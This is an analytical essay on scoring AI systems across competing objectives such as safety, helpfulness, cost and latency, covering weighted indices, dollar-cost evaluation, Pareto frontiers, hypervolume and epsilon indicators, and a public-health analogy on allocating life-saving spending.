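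This restriction makes the score easier to defend. To calculate a refusal rate, evaluators must decide which requests a model should refuse. Hardly anyone disputes that a model should refuse to help make nerve agents, but people would disagree about a request for a one-sided essay on immigration, and the resulting score would partly measure whether the model shared the evaluators' politics. The restriction also makes it more reasonable to favour refusals, since few people would consider answering a few more harmless questions as important as preventing a chemical attack.

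The drawback is that the index gives bias and manipulation a weight of zero, so a highly manipulative model could still rank first. Gray Swan's tracker covers both but keeps the results separate, so Gray Swan doesn't have to decide how to weigh them against chemical weapons.

The index also tests proprietary models and models with downloadable weights under different conditions. Artificial Analysis tests the proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs the downloadable ones on its own machines, without the classifiers that a company might add. This is a reasonable way to simulate a determined attacker, who could download a model and leave the classifiers out. It is less informative for a hospital that would run the same model with classifiers, which would probably block more harmful requests and more harmless ones too.

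Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) quotes Nvidia's view that testing legitimate requests as well as harmful ones helps teams check that stronger safeguards preserve useful behaviour. The combined score only partly helps with this check, because a large enough increase in refusals of harmful requests would hide a loss of helpfulness.

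Scale AI's *Fortress*, one of the tests behind the index, pairs more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with harmless counterparts and gives each model a risk score and an over-refusal score. Scale AI ranks models by risk alone and prints over-refusal in brackets. A program that refused everything would therefore rank first, although the bracketed score would show that it refused the harmless prompts too. The Safety Index includes a penalty for over-refusal in the ranking itself, but its readers have to accept the company's weights. The Risk Index described in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* takes a plain average of six tests of high-risk behaviour. This is also a decision about weights, because it counts a point on a virology test exactly as much as a point on any of the other five.

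### Putting a price on mistakes

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gains in safety can reduce accuracy and gains in privacy can reduce fairness, and there is no framework for navigating these trade-offs. For some objectives, money could provide one. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose that buyers express every objective in dollars and choose the system with the lowest expected cost per query:

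C + λ_L × L + λ_E × P(error) + λ_A × P(no answer).

C is the cost of running the model and L is the delay in seconds. The buyer would pay λ_L to save one second, λ_E to avoid one error, and λ_A to avoid one query going unanswered. These prices play the same role as the multiplier λ in the safety filter example, but a buyer can estimate them from wages, refunds and lawsuits. The paper maximises the negative of this formula, which is equivalent.

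Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per query and gets 10% of them wrong, while an expensive one costs 10 cents, gets 4% wrong and takes half a minute longer. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that for a hospital using a model to write medical notes, an error probably costs over $100, while delay might cost $1 a minute. Counting $100 per error, the cheap model costs the hospital $10.01 per query, almost all of it for errors, and the expensive one costs $4.60. For an online shop's search engine, they suggest about $1 per error. The cheap model then costs 11 cents per query and the expensive one 14 cents, even before counting customers who leave because the page is slow. The expensive model is therefore better for the hospital and the cheap one for the shop, and neither has to set an abstract weight for accuracy.

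The experiments compared six models on difficult questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Some were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and so cost more and take longer. If delay didn't matter, the reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. That threshold rose to $10 if delay cost $10 a minute, which is what someone earning $600 an hour is paid.

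They also tested cascades, in which a small model answers when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the question to a large model. The large model alone was usually better once a mistake cost ten cents or more. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which did fairly badly alone. This cascade was better than the large model for prices of error up to $10,000. How well a cascade works depends heavily on how well the first model's confidence predicts its errors.

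The main conclusion is that for work of any importance, buyers should usually choose the most capable model, because mistakes cost far more than running it. The exact thresholds are out of date, since they come from models available in 2025, and they are based on mathematics questions with definite answers. The conclusion still holds where a query costs cents and a mistake costs dollars. It is less certain for agents that work for hours on one task, because running them can also be expensive.

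The hard part is finding the price of an error. Zellinger and Thomson work through the case of medical diagnosis, using the cost of malpractice lawsuits. They take the average payout as $500,000. They estimate that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two thirds of lawsuits follow a real error. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then

(2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/1,500,

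and the price of an error is $500,000 ÷ 1,500, or about $333. (The paper also gives the figure as about $1,000, but its inputs lead to $333.)

This price covers only what a wrong diagnosis costs whoever pays the damages. On these figures, 1,499 of every 1,500 wrong diagnoses cost the payer nothing, however badly they harm the patient. A hospital that cares about its patients would set a much higher price, and the formula allows this. But it can't work out how much higher from the lawsuits, and some people doubt that such harms have a price at all.

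The same method can replace the weights on safety and helpfulness. Suppose that 1% of the requests to the hospital's chatbot are harmful and that each refusal of a harmless request wastes $2 of someone's time. Let h be the average damage in dollars when the chatbot complies with a harmful request. A costs 0.794 + 0.0002h dollars per request, B costs 0.598 + 0.001h, and C costs 0.459 + 0.002h. C is cheapest if h is below about $139, B is cheapest between $139 and $245, and A is cheapest above $245.

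If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, C is cheapest up to about $1,400, and A is cheapest only above about $2,500. So two hospitals could agree on how bad each kind of mistake is and still need different chatbots, because one gets more harmful requests. A weight on percentages combines how bad a failure is with how often situations arise where it could happen, while this calculation treats them separately.

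Buyers can rarely be sure of such prices. Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best model for a range of prices, since the same model is often best across the whole range. In the first version of the example, a hospital that thinks the damage is somewhere between $300 and $300,000 should buy A and doesn't need a more exact estimate.

### Whether one number can represent every goal

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that intelligence and its associated abilities can serve to maximise a scalar reward, which is a single number. It accepts that an agent may have several objectives, but suggests that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that agents should receive a vector of rewards, with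 one number for each objective. Both papers are about building intelligent agents, but what a single number can represent matters just as much when comparing finished systems.

Vamplew and colleagues first point out that a weighted sum can miss some points on the Pareto frontier, as it misses E in the running example. This is correct, but it is an objection to weighted sums and not to scalar scores in general, since the minimum and soft maximin also produce a single number.

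Their next example is the lexicographic ordering, in which the smallest gain in safety outweighs any amount of helpfulness. If scores can take any value, no scalar can represent this ordering. Each level of safety would need its own interval on the number line to hold the possible helpfulness scores, and there are too many levels for the intervals to fit without overlapping. Real evaluations can easily avoid this problem because evaluators round scores. If safety (S) and helpfulness (H) are both whole percentages, the formula 101S + H gives exactly the lexicographic ranking, since one point of safety adds 101 and helpfulness adds at most 100.

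Rewarding the minimum score also causes problems when an agent is scored repeatedly over time. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for safety and none for helpfulness on Monday, then the reverse on Tuesday. Its total for each goal is 10, but a trainer who rewards the lower score each day gives it nothing, the same as an agent that did no work. The trainer could instead wait until Tuesday evening and reward the lower of the two totals, which is still a single number. The agent would then have a harder time learning which of its actions earned the reward.

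Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days, and they conclude that a single signal couldn't combine pain and hunger. This argument is less convincing, because a single score could give hunger more weight the longer the animal goes without food.

Their best argument is that an agent trained on a combined score has to relearn when the goals change. Suppose an agent learns from the equal-weighted mean of safety and helpfulness, and finds two ways of doing its job. One scores 80 for safety and 97 for helpfulness, like system C, and the other scores 97 and 80. The agent receives 88.5 for both. Then a scandal leads the hospital to raise safety's weight to 0.75, so the first way is now worth 84.25 and the second 92.75. Because the agent recorded only 88.5 for each, it has to try both again under the new reward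 to learn which is better. An agent that had kept the separate scores could switch to the second way at once.

A defender of scalar reward could reply that an agent rewarded with one number may still observe safety and helpfulness separately in its environment. It could then learn to predict both and adapt when the reward changes. That would work, but only because the agent had kept the information that the scalar leaves out.

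The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and his colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expect a general solution to cover those cases too. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors are the general ones. This is mathematically right, but an agent with a vector of rewards still has to choose actions, and in their account it does so by maximising a measure of utility that captures the desired trade-offs. They therefore accept that something must combine the objectives, and object mainly to combining them before the agent has learned.

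Evaluators can avoid this loss with almost no extra work. Artificial Analysis or any other company that ranks models can publish the separate rates along with the combined score, so a hospital that disagrees with the weights can apply its own. A developer who has trained a model on a fixed mixture of safety and helpfulness can't change the mixture as easily and may have to retrain the model.

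## Comparing systems by their whole range of trade-offs

Supporters of the frontier view would publish the separate rates without a combined score. They would have the evaluator discard every dominated system, show buyers the rest, and leave the choice to the people affected by the results.

An evaluator can drop D without asking anyone how much each objective matters, because B dominates it. But the choice among A, B, C and E depends on what the buyer cares about. A children's charity might want A and a team of security researchers might want C, in which case a single ranking would put the wrong system first for at least one of them.

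People may also make better trade-offs when they can see what is available. Most committee members could choose between scores of 98 and 70 and scores of 90 and 90, even though few could say how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) describes a similar change in engineering. The classic approach reduces several objectives to one before searching for a solution, while modern methods often search for a set of interesting solutions.

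The frontier gives little guidance on which system to choose. A program that refuses every request stays on it because no other system scores 100% for safety. In a hospital, patients bear most of the consequences of the choice but rarely sit on the purchasing committee. The committee still needs minimum scores or weights for the goals to pick a system, but it can wait to set them until it has seen the alternatives on the frontier.

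### One model at many settings

So far each system has been a single row in a table, but developers and customers can often adjust a system, which gives it a curve of possible scores. In the invented safety filter example from earlier, B's helpfulness at safety s is 100 − (s − 80)² / 10. The table compares B with each other system at the same level of safety.

| Safety (%) | B's helpfulness at that setting (%) | Other system | Its helpfulness (%) |
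|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | C | 97 |
| 88 | 93.6 | D | 85 |
| 93 | 83.1 | E | 77 |
| 98 | 67.6 | A | 70 |

B costs 40 cents at every setting, so it dominates C, D and E when its setting can be adjusted. Of the other systems, only A stays on the frontier, because it is cheaper than B and slightly more helpful at 98% safety. A comparison of default settings would have kept C and E on the frontier, and some of the differences between systems would have come from how the developers set their filters.

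This matters only to people who can change the setting. If B's developer locks the filter at 90%, the hospital can't use the rest of the curve and should still consider C and E.

Plotting performance against cost gives similar curves, since a model often does better when it uses more tokens. Artificial Analysis, for example, labels results in its Intelligence Index with the model's effort setting. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argued for reporting cost and plotted the accuracy of coding agents against their price in dollars. Simple methods, such as retrying when the code failed a test, did as well as much more elaborate agents and cost far less. Those agents are now obsolete, but a table of accuracy alone would still not show this kind of waste.

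### Why no weights select E

Now suppose again that the five systems are fixed. E is on the frontier, but no non-negative weights select it.

To see why, imagine that the hospital sends five eighths of its requests to B and three eighths to A, at random. Its average safety is

5/8 × 90 + 3/8 × 98 = 93,

the same as E's. Its average helpfulness is 82.5, against E's 77, and its average cost is 32.5 cents, against E's 40. A weighted sum gives this mixture a score between A's and B's. If helpfulness or cost has any weight, the mixture scores higher than E, so A or B must too. If only safety counts, A wins outright.

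On a graph with safety along the bottom and helpfulness up the side, E lies in a dent, 5.5 points below the straight line from B to A. Systems with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and the system with the highest sum is the last one this line touches as it moves outward. Changing the weights tilts the line, but it always reaches A or B after passing E, so E never has the highest sum. A frontier point in such a dent is called *unsupported*.

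*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines a standard way of mapping a frontier by optimising a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights. In the running example, an evaluator who tried safety weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would find C five times, B three times and A three times, but would never find E.

An advocate of weights could suggest that the hospital buy both A and B and split requests between them, which works if only averages matter and two contracts cost no more than one. It works less well against an attacker, who can repeat a request until it goes to B. A hospital that wants one system with at least 92% safety and 75% helpfulness has a good reason to buy E.

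Other scoring rules can select E. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (Tanabe and Li, 2023) describes a popular rule in which the buyer sets a desired score for each objective and picks the system with the smallest worst shortfall. If the hospital hopes for 95% safety and 80% helpfulness, E's worst shortfall is 3 points, compared with 5 for B, 7 for D, 10 for A and 15 for C.

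### Hypervolume and its reference point

Suppose one supplier sells A, B and C and another sells a different range. Hypervolume gives each range a number. To calculate it for A, B and C on safety and helpfulness, we first choose a *reference point*, a pair of scores that serves as the bottom of the scale, such as 50 and 50. Each system covers the rectangle between the reference point and its own scores. B scores 90 on both, so it covers 40 × 40 = 1,600.

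The hypervolume is the area that at least one of the rectangles covers, with overlaps counted once. It is easiest to work out in vertical strips:

- For safety from 50 to 80, C's rectangle is the tallest: 30 × 47 = 1,410.
- For safety from 80 to 90, B's is the tallest: 10 × 40 = 400.
- For safety from 90 to 98, only A's remains: 8 × 20 = 160.

The total is 1,970. With three objectives the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

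A system's separate contribution is the area that the range would lose without it. A contributes its strip of 160. B contributes the part of its rectangle that lies beyond C on safety and beyond A on helpfulness, which is 10 × 20 = 200. C contributes the part of its rectangle above B's, which is 30 × 7 = 210.

If one range dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume, and Tanabe and Li note that few indicators guarantee this. Evaluators also don't need an exchange rate between dollars and percentage points, because switching from dollars to cents multiplies every hypervolume by 100 and doesn't change the ranking.

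But the reference point has a large effect:

| Reference point (safety, helpfulness) | Total | A's contribution | B's contribution | C's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 9,220 | 560 | 200 | 560 |
| 50, 50 | 1,970 | 160 | 200 | 210 |
| 75, 65 | 450 | 40 | 200 | 35 |

B's contribution doesn't change when the reference point moves, because A and C limit it on both sides. A and C are at the ends of the range, so their strips extend to the reference point and grow as it moves away. A and C each seem almost three times as valuable as B when the reference point is zero, but B seems at least five times as valuable as either with the last reference point.

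The choice of reference point can also reverse the order of two suppliers. If one sells A and C and the other sells only B, the first has the larger hypervolume at (50, 50), by 1,770 to 1,600, but the second has the larger at (75, 65), by 375 to 250. A higher reference point gives less credit for extreme scores on one objective and favours balanced systems. Choosing it is a value judgement, much like choosing weights, though readers are less likely to notice it.

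### Hypervolume in recent evaluations

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) used hypervolume in *MoMHa* to compare *harnesses*, the code around a language model that writes its prompts, directs its calls and reads its answers. In their system, also called MoMHa, the coding agent Claude Code writes a harness, checks its accuracy, safety and token use, and tries to improve it. The search took about 100 evaluations for each of seven kinds of task and about 25 for each of three kinds of safety test. Mukherjee and Tanjim then ran the harnesses with 12 models on 17 sets of tasks.

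MoMHa's developers compared 15 methods, including variants of their own. Each method had 12 points, one per model, giving its average accuracy, safety and token efficiency. MoMHa had the highest hypervolume, at 0.481. An earlier method, MH, which searched in much the same way but only for accuracy, scored 0.362. The best outside method, APE, which rewrites only the harness's prompts, scored 0.406.

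DSPy, another prompt-writing method, came last among the outside methods at 0.181, partly because of how token efficiency was scaled. Efficiency was 1 at 20 tokens per example and fell to 0 at 1,632 and above. On the seven kinds of task used in the search, DSPy averaged 2,229 tokens, so it got almost no credit for efficiency and therefore very little volume. Yet it had the highest accuracy on those tasks, 54.2% against MoMHa's 53.9%.

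Mukherjee and Tanjim also calculated a combined score by multiplying accuracy by safety and dividing by the logarithm of the token count. They estimated that going from 500 to 2,000 tokens lowers this score by only about 20%. Averaged over the 12 models and ten of the 17 sets of tasks, DSPy scored 0.384, second to MoMHa's 0.434. So DSPy was either the runner-up or the worst outside method, depending mostly on how the researchers scored tokens. MoMHa came first both ways, which makes its lead more convincing.

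The separate contributions are harder to interpret. DSPy contributed the most, 0.0104, because it alone covered a region of high accuracy and high cost. MoMHa contributed 0.0098, and 11 of the 15 methods, including MH, contributed nothing. A zero means only that the other methods together cover everything that the method covers. If a supplier added an exact copy of B to the running example, both copies would contribute zero, even though B would be as good as before. MH's zero therefore doesn't by itself show that a search for accuracy alone isn't enough, though Mukherjee and Tanjim regard it as the clearest evidence of this.

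MoMHa's search maximised a weighted sum rather than hypervolume. The sum counted accuracy and safety equally and treated a saving of 1,000 tokens as equal to one percentage point of accuracy. The search would therefore not have selected a harness that lay in a dent in the frontier, as E does.

*Assessing Sovereignty in Multi-Agent Collaborations* uses dominance and hypervolume to evaluate groups of AI agents that act for different organisations. These agents have private incentives, shared objectives and limits on what they may do, so the paper treats evaluating them as a problem with several objectives and some firm constraints. In experiments in CAMEL, an environment where language-model agents work together, these tools revealed behaviour that could not be seen from single scores.

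Suppose two agents, each representing a company, negotiate how to split a gain of 100. A 50–50 split and a 90–10 split have the same total score, but they are different points on a graph with one axis for each company. A requirement that each company get at least 20 would rule out the 90–10 split.

### What separate scores for each range can't establish

Suppose the supplier of A, B and C has a competitor that sells only D. With a reference point of (50, 50), the two ranges have hypervolumes of 1,970 and 1,330. The first range is clearly better, since B dominates D. If the competitor adds E, its hypervolume rises to 1,465. This is still well below 1,970, but the first range is no longer better in the same sense, because none of its systems dominates E. A buyer who sees only the two hypervolumes can't tell whether the first range dominates everything the competitor sells.

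Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, prove that this problem extends far beyond hypervolume. They call one range better than another if, for every point in the second, the first has a point at least as good on every objective, and the reverse isn't true. They then consider indicators that assign a number to each range separately, such as its hypervolume, its size or the spread of its points. No such indicator, or finite combination of them, is enough to determine in every case whether one range is better than another. At best, most of the proposed indicators can show that the first range isn't worse, so it may be better or the two may be incomparable.

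The theorem applies when there are at least two objectives, scores can take any value, and a range can contain any number of points. Zitzler and colleagues also assume that nothing is known about the buyer's preferences beyond dominance. They further assume that each method produces one range, so they do not account for random variation between runs.

A counting argument shows why. On a line that slopes down to the right on the graph, no point dominates another, so any selection of points from the line could be a frontier. To make every comparison correctly, the indicators would have to give different values to any two different selections. But there are more selections of points from a line than finite lists of real numbers, so some selections must share the same values.

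Real scores are rounded, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. If safety and helpfulness are whole percentages, there are only finitely many possible frontiers, and someone could list in a table which are better than which. But nobody would want to use that table, and the example of D and E shows that the problem with hypervolume remains even when scores are whole numbers.

Zitzler and colleagues show that a well-designed *binary indicator*, which looks at two ranges together, avoids the limitation. The additive *epsilon indicator* is a common example. It asks how many points someone would have to add to every score in range X before X matched or beat everything in range Y. For systems x and y with scores xᵢ and yᵢ on objective i, the formula is

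ε(X, Y) = the largest value, over all y in Y, of [the smallest value, over all x in X, of max(yᵢ − xᵢ)],

where the maximum is over the objectives. A negative number means that X has points to spare.

Let X consist of A, B and C, and let Y consist of D and E. B beats D by at least two points on both objectives, so X needs −2 extra points to match D. B falls three points short of E on safety, and A and C fall further short on helpfulness or safety, so X needs 3 extra points to match E. The larger of the two is ε(X, Y) = 3. In the other direction, Y needs 5 extra points to match A, 5 to match B and 12 to match C, so ε(Y, X) = 12.

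X is better than Y exactly when ε(X, Y) is zero or less and ε(Y, X) is above zero. Here both numbers are positive, so neither range is better, though X comes much closer to covering Y than Y does to covering X. If the competitor withdraws E, the numbers become −2 and 12, so X is better. The indicator therefore distinguishes the two cases that the hypervolumes left unclear.

The units affect the size of each number but not whether it is positive. Once cost is included, someone has to decide how many cents count as much as one percentage point. Comparing ranges in pairs also takes more work and may not produce a ranking. The 15 methods in the MoMHa study would need 210 epsilon values, and many pairs might be incomparable.

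### How much dominance rules out

Dominance becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. Suppose two systems have random scores on m independent objectives. The first has an even chance of beating the second on each objective, so the probability that it dominates is

(1/2)^m.

Suppose two systems are equally likely to score higher on each objective, independently of the other objectives. The chance that a particular one dominates the other, meaning it scores higher on every objective, is then 1 in 4 with two objectives, 1 in 8 with three and 1 in 1,024 with ten. Among 20 such systems there are 190 pairs, and with ten objectives the expected number of pairs in which one system dominates the other is only about 0.4. An evaluator who scored all 20 systems on all ten objectives would have 200 scores and usually still couldn't rule out any system.

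Real scores aren't independent, and a recent study of public votes shows how much this matters. On arena websites, people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site usually ranks the models by a single score. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) kept the results for different kinds of request separate and looked for the frontier. The objectives in the main dataset were general requests, code, mathematics, creative writing and following instructions.

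The table compares their results with the average size the frontier would have if scores were independent. For n models and m objectives, that average is the sum of (−1)^(k+1) × C(n, k) / k^(m−1) for k from 1 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n.

| Votes on | Models | Objectives | Average frontier if scores were independent | Actual frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
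| General chat | 35 | 5 | 21.5 | 3 |
| Web search | 8 | 9 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Images | 12 | 8 | 11.6 | 3 |

The actual frontiers are much smaller, presumably because a model that is good at code is usually good at mathematics too. This is true even though Shan and colleagues discard a model only if another is strictly better on every objective, a rule that keeps more models than ordinary dominance. So comparing models on five or even eight objectives can still rule out most of them when the objectives are different kinds of skill. More models stay on the frontier when the objectives conflict. For example, safety and helpfulness alone are enough to keep A, B, C and E there.

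The frontier also depends on which objectives the evaluator includes. On general requests, code and mathematics, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the frontier, out of 35 chat models dating from 2025 or earlier. When Shan and colleagues replaced general requests with following instructions, versions of GPT-4o and Grok 3 joined it. The main analysis left out ties, meaning votes that named no winner. Counting each tie as half a win for both models added a fourth chat model, MiniMax-M1, to the frontier but didn't change the other two frontiers.

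Finding a frontier reliably can take a huge number of votes. Shan and colleagues designed a method to reduce that number. It compares each undecided model with random opponents on each objective and estimates how often the model wins. When the margins are large enough, it accepts the model as part of the frontier or rejects it, then uses the remaining votes on closer cases. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples it. They prove that, in the worst case, no method could do much better.

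They tested the method by repeatedly drawing votes from the existing records, with an error limit of 5%. On the chat data it needed about 87 million draws on average, while a similar method that spread its votes evenly over all models needed 1.4 billion. The records contained only 73,135 usable votes, so a live website following this procedure would need more than 1,000 times as many to determine the positions of 35 models. The method may be more cautious than necessary, since it made no mistakes in 300 runs on the three datasets. But a frontier drawn from a few thousand votes could still easily include or leave out a model by mistake.

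The practical answer to having too many objectives is to use fewer. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* advises users of AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and improves them over many rounds, to use three to five metrics. With too many, nearly every program is best at something, so the comparison no longer helps users choose between them. To reach that number, it suggests combining metrics, selecting some of them, or using principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that replaces many measurements with a few combinations that capture most of the variation.

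All three methods bring back the decisions that the frontier was meant to avoid. Combining metrics requires weights, and selecting some of them gives the others a weight of zero. PCA bases its weights on how much the scores vary, which may have little to do with importance. If 19 systems refuse every request for help with nerve agents and one refuses 97%, the scores vary little, but a buyer would want to know about the exception. PCA can also give a metric a negative weight, so that a system's combined score rises when it gets worse on that metric.

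Combining scores can still make sense. Google Cloud warns that when AlphaEvolve works with separate scores for five benchmarks, it can fit some of them too closely, and that using only their sum gave programs that did better on new benchmarks. Weights also matter less when the scores in a group rise and fall together. If the same models lead in code and mathematics, an evaluator can average the two without changing the frontier much. But averaging safety and helpfulness would hide from the buyer that A is the safest system and C the most helpful.

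## Judging how effort and concessions are spread across tasks

A hospital that scores an AI system's safety and helpfulness separately still averages each score over thousands of requests, so it can't see which kinds of requests get harmful answers or needless refusals. People who hold the fourth view want evaluators to check this. Their best argument is that a developer can make a sensible trade-off on each kind of request and still end up with a wasteful system overall.

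Suppose a chatbot has one filter for medical questions and another for cybersecurity, with a separate team in charge of each. If the medical team loosened its strict filter, the chatbot would answer 20 more legitimate questions a month but also give one more harmful answer. The team decides against this because a harmful medical answer could kill someone, while the people with legitimate questions can ask a pharmacist.

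The cybersecurity filter is loose. If that team tightened it enough to stop five harmful answers a month, the chatbot would turn away ten more legitimate requests. This team also refuses to change its filter, because those requests come from people who defend networks for a living.

Both decisions are defensible. Neither slice is wasteful by itself, since each team can gain on one objective only by losing on the other. But consider what happens if both teams give way:

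| Change | Harmful answers | Legitimate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the medical filter | +1 | +20 |
| Tighten the cybersecurity filter | −5 | −10 |
| Both | −4 | +10 |

The medical team was giving up 20 legitimate answers to prevent one harmful answer, while the cybersecurity team wouldn't give up even two. Having the medical team refuse less and the cybersecurity team refuse more makes the chatbot both safer and more helpful.

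A system can also improve its overall results by shifting effort between tasks. One version of system B spends 70 cents on each coding job and 10 cents on each medical question, and handles equal numbers of both. Suppose spending another 10 cents per medical question would raise the share of correct answers by six points, and spending 10 cents less per coding job would lower the share of successful jobs by one point. Moving the money would then raise the overall success rate by 2.5 points without increasing total spending.

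### Why the exchange rates should be equal

Write xᵢ for the number of harmful answers that the developer lets through in slice i, and Hᵢ(xᵢ) for the largest number of legitimate answers the chatbot can give in that slice at that level of harm. A developer who will accept X harmful answers in total wants to maximise

H₁(x₁) + H₂(x₂) + … + Hₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X.

Now move a small number d of harmful answers from slice 2 to slice 1, by tightening one filter and loosening the other. The total number of legitimate answers changes by about

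[H₁′(x₁) − H₂′(x₂)] × d.

If the bracket is positive, the move helps. If it is negative, the opposite move helps. The developer runs out of improvements of this kind only when the bracket is zero for every pair of slices, which means

H₁′(x₁) = H₂′(x₂) = … = Hₙ′(xₙ) = λ.

Each slope is the number of extra legitimate answers gained in its slice per extra harmful answer allowed. The slopes share a common value, λ, which is also the rate at which total legitimate answers would rise if the limit on total harm were loosened.

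To see how far the chatbot is from this point, suppose it now lets through 10 harmful answers a month in medicine and 100 in cybersecurity, and that the exchange rate is 25 − x/2 in medicine and 12 − x/10 in cybersecurity, where x is the number of harmful answers a month in that field. The current rates are then 20 and 2. If the developer allows 30 more harmful answers in medicine and 30 fewer in cybersecurity, the numbers become 40 and 70 and both rates equal 5. The gap between the rates shrinks steadily from 18 to zero, averaging 9, so the chatbot gives 30 × 9 = 270 more legitimate answers a month while the total number of harmful answers stays at 110.

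Slices at the end of their range are an exception. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask how to synthesize a nerve agent, so allowing the first harmful answer in that slice might gain only one legitimate answer. If λ is 5, the developer should keep that slice at zero harmful answers, even though its exchange rate is lower than the others'.

The condition also depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each further concession in a slice gains less than the one before. Suppose instead that allowing x harmful answers in either of two slices gained x² legitimate ones. An even split of ten harmful answers would equalise the rates but gain only 50 legitimate answers, the fewest of any split, while putting all ten in one slice would gain 100.

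### What the comparison assumes

The table counts a harmful medical answer and a harmful cybersecurity answer as equally bad. If the medical answer is five times as bad, making both changes leaves total harm unchanged, and if it is seven times as bad, total harm increases.

The old settings are still wasteful in that case, because a different pair of changes improves on them. A harmful cybersecurity answer counts as one unit of harm and a harmful medical answer as seven. Letting through one more harmful medical answer adds seven units of harm and gains 20 legitimate answers. Stopping eight harmful cybersecurity answers removes eight units and loses 16 legitimate answers. Together, the two changes reduce harm by one unit and add four legitimate answers.

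The waste disappears only when the medical answer is ten times as bad, since both slices then give two legitimate answers per unit of harm. In general, if sᵢ is the severity of a harmful answer in slice i and vᵢ is the value of a legitimate one, the developer should equalise

vᵢ × Hᵢ′(xᵢ) / sᵢ.

A developer who is confident that the ratio is below ten can therefore conclude that the medical filter is too strict relative to the other one, without knowing the exact severities.

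Some people would refuse to add these harms together, because loosening the medical filter puts patients at risk, while tightening the other filter mainly protects companies. If an evaluator scores harm and helpfulness separately in each slice, the new settings don't dominate the old ones, because harm in medicine has gone up. The charge of waste therefore depends on letting a gain for one group make up for a loss to another, which separate standards are meant to prevent.

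The rates also hold only for small changes. A developer who treated the rates of 20 and 2 as fixed and moved 40 harmful answers would expect 720 more legitimate ones. With the curves above, the gain would be 240, which is less than the gain from moving 30. The developer also needs filters that can distinguish the slices. Once the medical filter is looser, some attackers may disguise other requests as medical questions, which would worsen the exchange rate for that slice.

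### Lives lost to poor allocation

Governments face the same problem when they spend money to save lives through road safety, medicine and pollution control. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

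Price differences alone don't prove waste, since a government might fund only the most cost-effective measures. Tengs and John Graham therefore estimated in 1996 how widely 185 of the measures were in use. According to Tengs's later report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.23 million. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, gives the study's more famous version of this result, which is that the same money could have saved 60,200 more lives a year. The country could also have saved as many lives as it did for $31.1 billion less. That is more than the whole budget, which is possible only because some measures save more money than they cost.

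For programmes of this kind, equal exchange rates mean a single cut-off price. The government funds every measure that costs less than that price per year of life saved, and none that costs more. With a budget of $21.4 billion, the cut-off was about $600,000.

Tengs also tried out other ways to set priorities, using ten of the measures and the roughly $210 million that the country was spending on them:

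| Where the money goes first | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Actual spending | 7,645 |
| Measures that affect the most people | 8,999 |
| Measures that save the most years of life | 8,357 |
| Measures with the lowest total cost | 8,367 |
| Measures with the lowest cost per year of life | 9,325 |

Every rule did better than actual spending, even though three of them ignore the exchange rate between money and years of life.

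One pair of measures shows how large the gaps could be. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them were not screened. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 from the plants to the screening would have gained the children 192 years of life and, at the stated rate, lost about three days of life to the plants' emissions.

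Heinzerling, a law professor, argues that the national totals are unreliable. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of those into force. Yet Tengs had testified that the study counted only 20 of the 185 as completely unused, so it must have treated at least 59 of the other 79 environmental measures as partly in use although no agency required them. If companies weren't spending money on these measures, that money couldn't be moved to better ones. Tengs replied that, according to the experts she and Graham consulted, companies might have adopted some of the measures voluntarily. Heinzerling finds this implausible for such expensive measures.

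The list also contained duplicates, including five entries for radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants. Two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass factories differed by a factor of 22. The study left out nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, which made pollution control look worse than it was. It also discounted future years of life by 5% a year. If a measure saved a 35-year-old who then lived to 77, the last of those years counted as only an eighth of a year. Since pollution control often prevents cancers that would appear decades later, discounting also made it look worse.

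These objections badly weaken the claim that reallocation could double the years of life saved. The study didn't list which measures it treated as in use, so outsiders can't recalculate the total. The comparison between newborns and phosphorus plants is more reliable. The two prices differ by a factor of about 23,000, so an error as large as the one found at the glass factories wouldn't come close to reversing it.

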